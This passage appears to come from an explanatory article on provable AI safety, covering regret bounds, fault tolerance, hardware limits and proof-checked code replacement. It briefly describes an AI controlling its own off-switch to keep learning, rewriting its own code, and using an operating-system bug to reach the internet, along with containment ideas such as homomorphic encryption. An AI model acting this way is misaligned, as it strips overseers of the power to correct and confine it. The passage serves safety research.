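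Byrnes also argues that an AI able to invent new concepts must choose what to think about according to what it finds rewarding. He expects that, by default, such an AI would work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning. Kosoy agreed that agents need to direct their own thinking, and said an early version of her metacognitive agents was meant to formalize this. She did not think this need undermined her approach. In her framework, an inner agent with the wrong goal appears as a malign hypothesis in the prior. The theory can therefore describe the problem, but designers still need a proof that such a hypothesis cannot take control.

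### Proofs about code and hardware

A regret bound describes a mathematical algorithm, so the designers also need reasons to believe that the physical machine runs that algorithm. Suppose a fault replaces the algorithm with something else, with probability at most e at each step. A fault at step t can cost at most γᵗ, the weight of everything from that step on. Added up over all steps, this gives

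extra regret ≤ e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

The extra regret is therefore at most e times the effective horizon. If the pump program makes one decision a minute and has an effective horizon of one year, or 525,600 steps, faults add at most 0.01 to the regret as long as e is below about one in 53 million. The bound covers both accidental faults and unauthorized rewrites. Error correction can make random faults that rare, but it offers little protection against a program that searches for ways to change its own code.

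To rule out such rewrites, the designers have to show that the program affects the world only through its intended outputs. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that uses a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy suggests that homomorphic encryption could in principle prevent this. It lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. Without it, the designers would need proofs or other strong evidence about the operating system and the hardware, much as in the proof-based approach.

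A change of hardware can also invalidate a guarantee. Wang and colleagues show that a learner needs no more examples after a move to an equally general computer, though it may run more slowly. But a learner with a fixed amount of memory cannot learn every rule of the form "unsafe if the number is at least k", where k is a whole number, even though the set of these rules has a VC dimension of only 1. Every real computer has limited memory, so designers have to check that theirs has enough for the environments in the theorem. They also have to check that it is fast enough, because the pump program needs an answer every minute.

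The designers can allow some changes even to the fixed part if a separate checker accepts new code only with a proof that it always gives the same outputs as the old code, and gives them fast enough. The regret bound still applies because the algorithm has not changed. Each proof is about particular code, and the same checker handles every later replacement, so the new code does not have to approve any itself. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the designers, not the program, rely on the general principle that the checker accepts only true theorems. This arrangement allows any number of faster successors but excludes any that would make better decisions by using a different algorithm.
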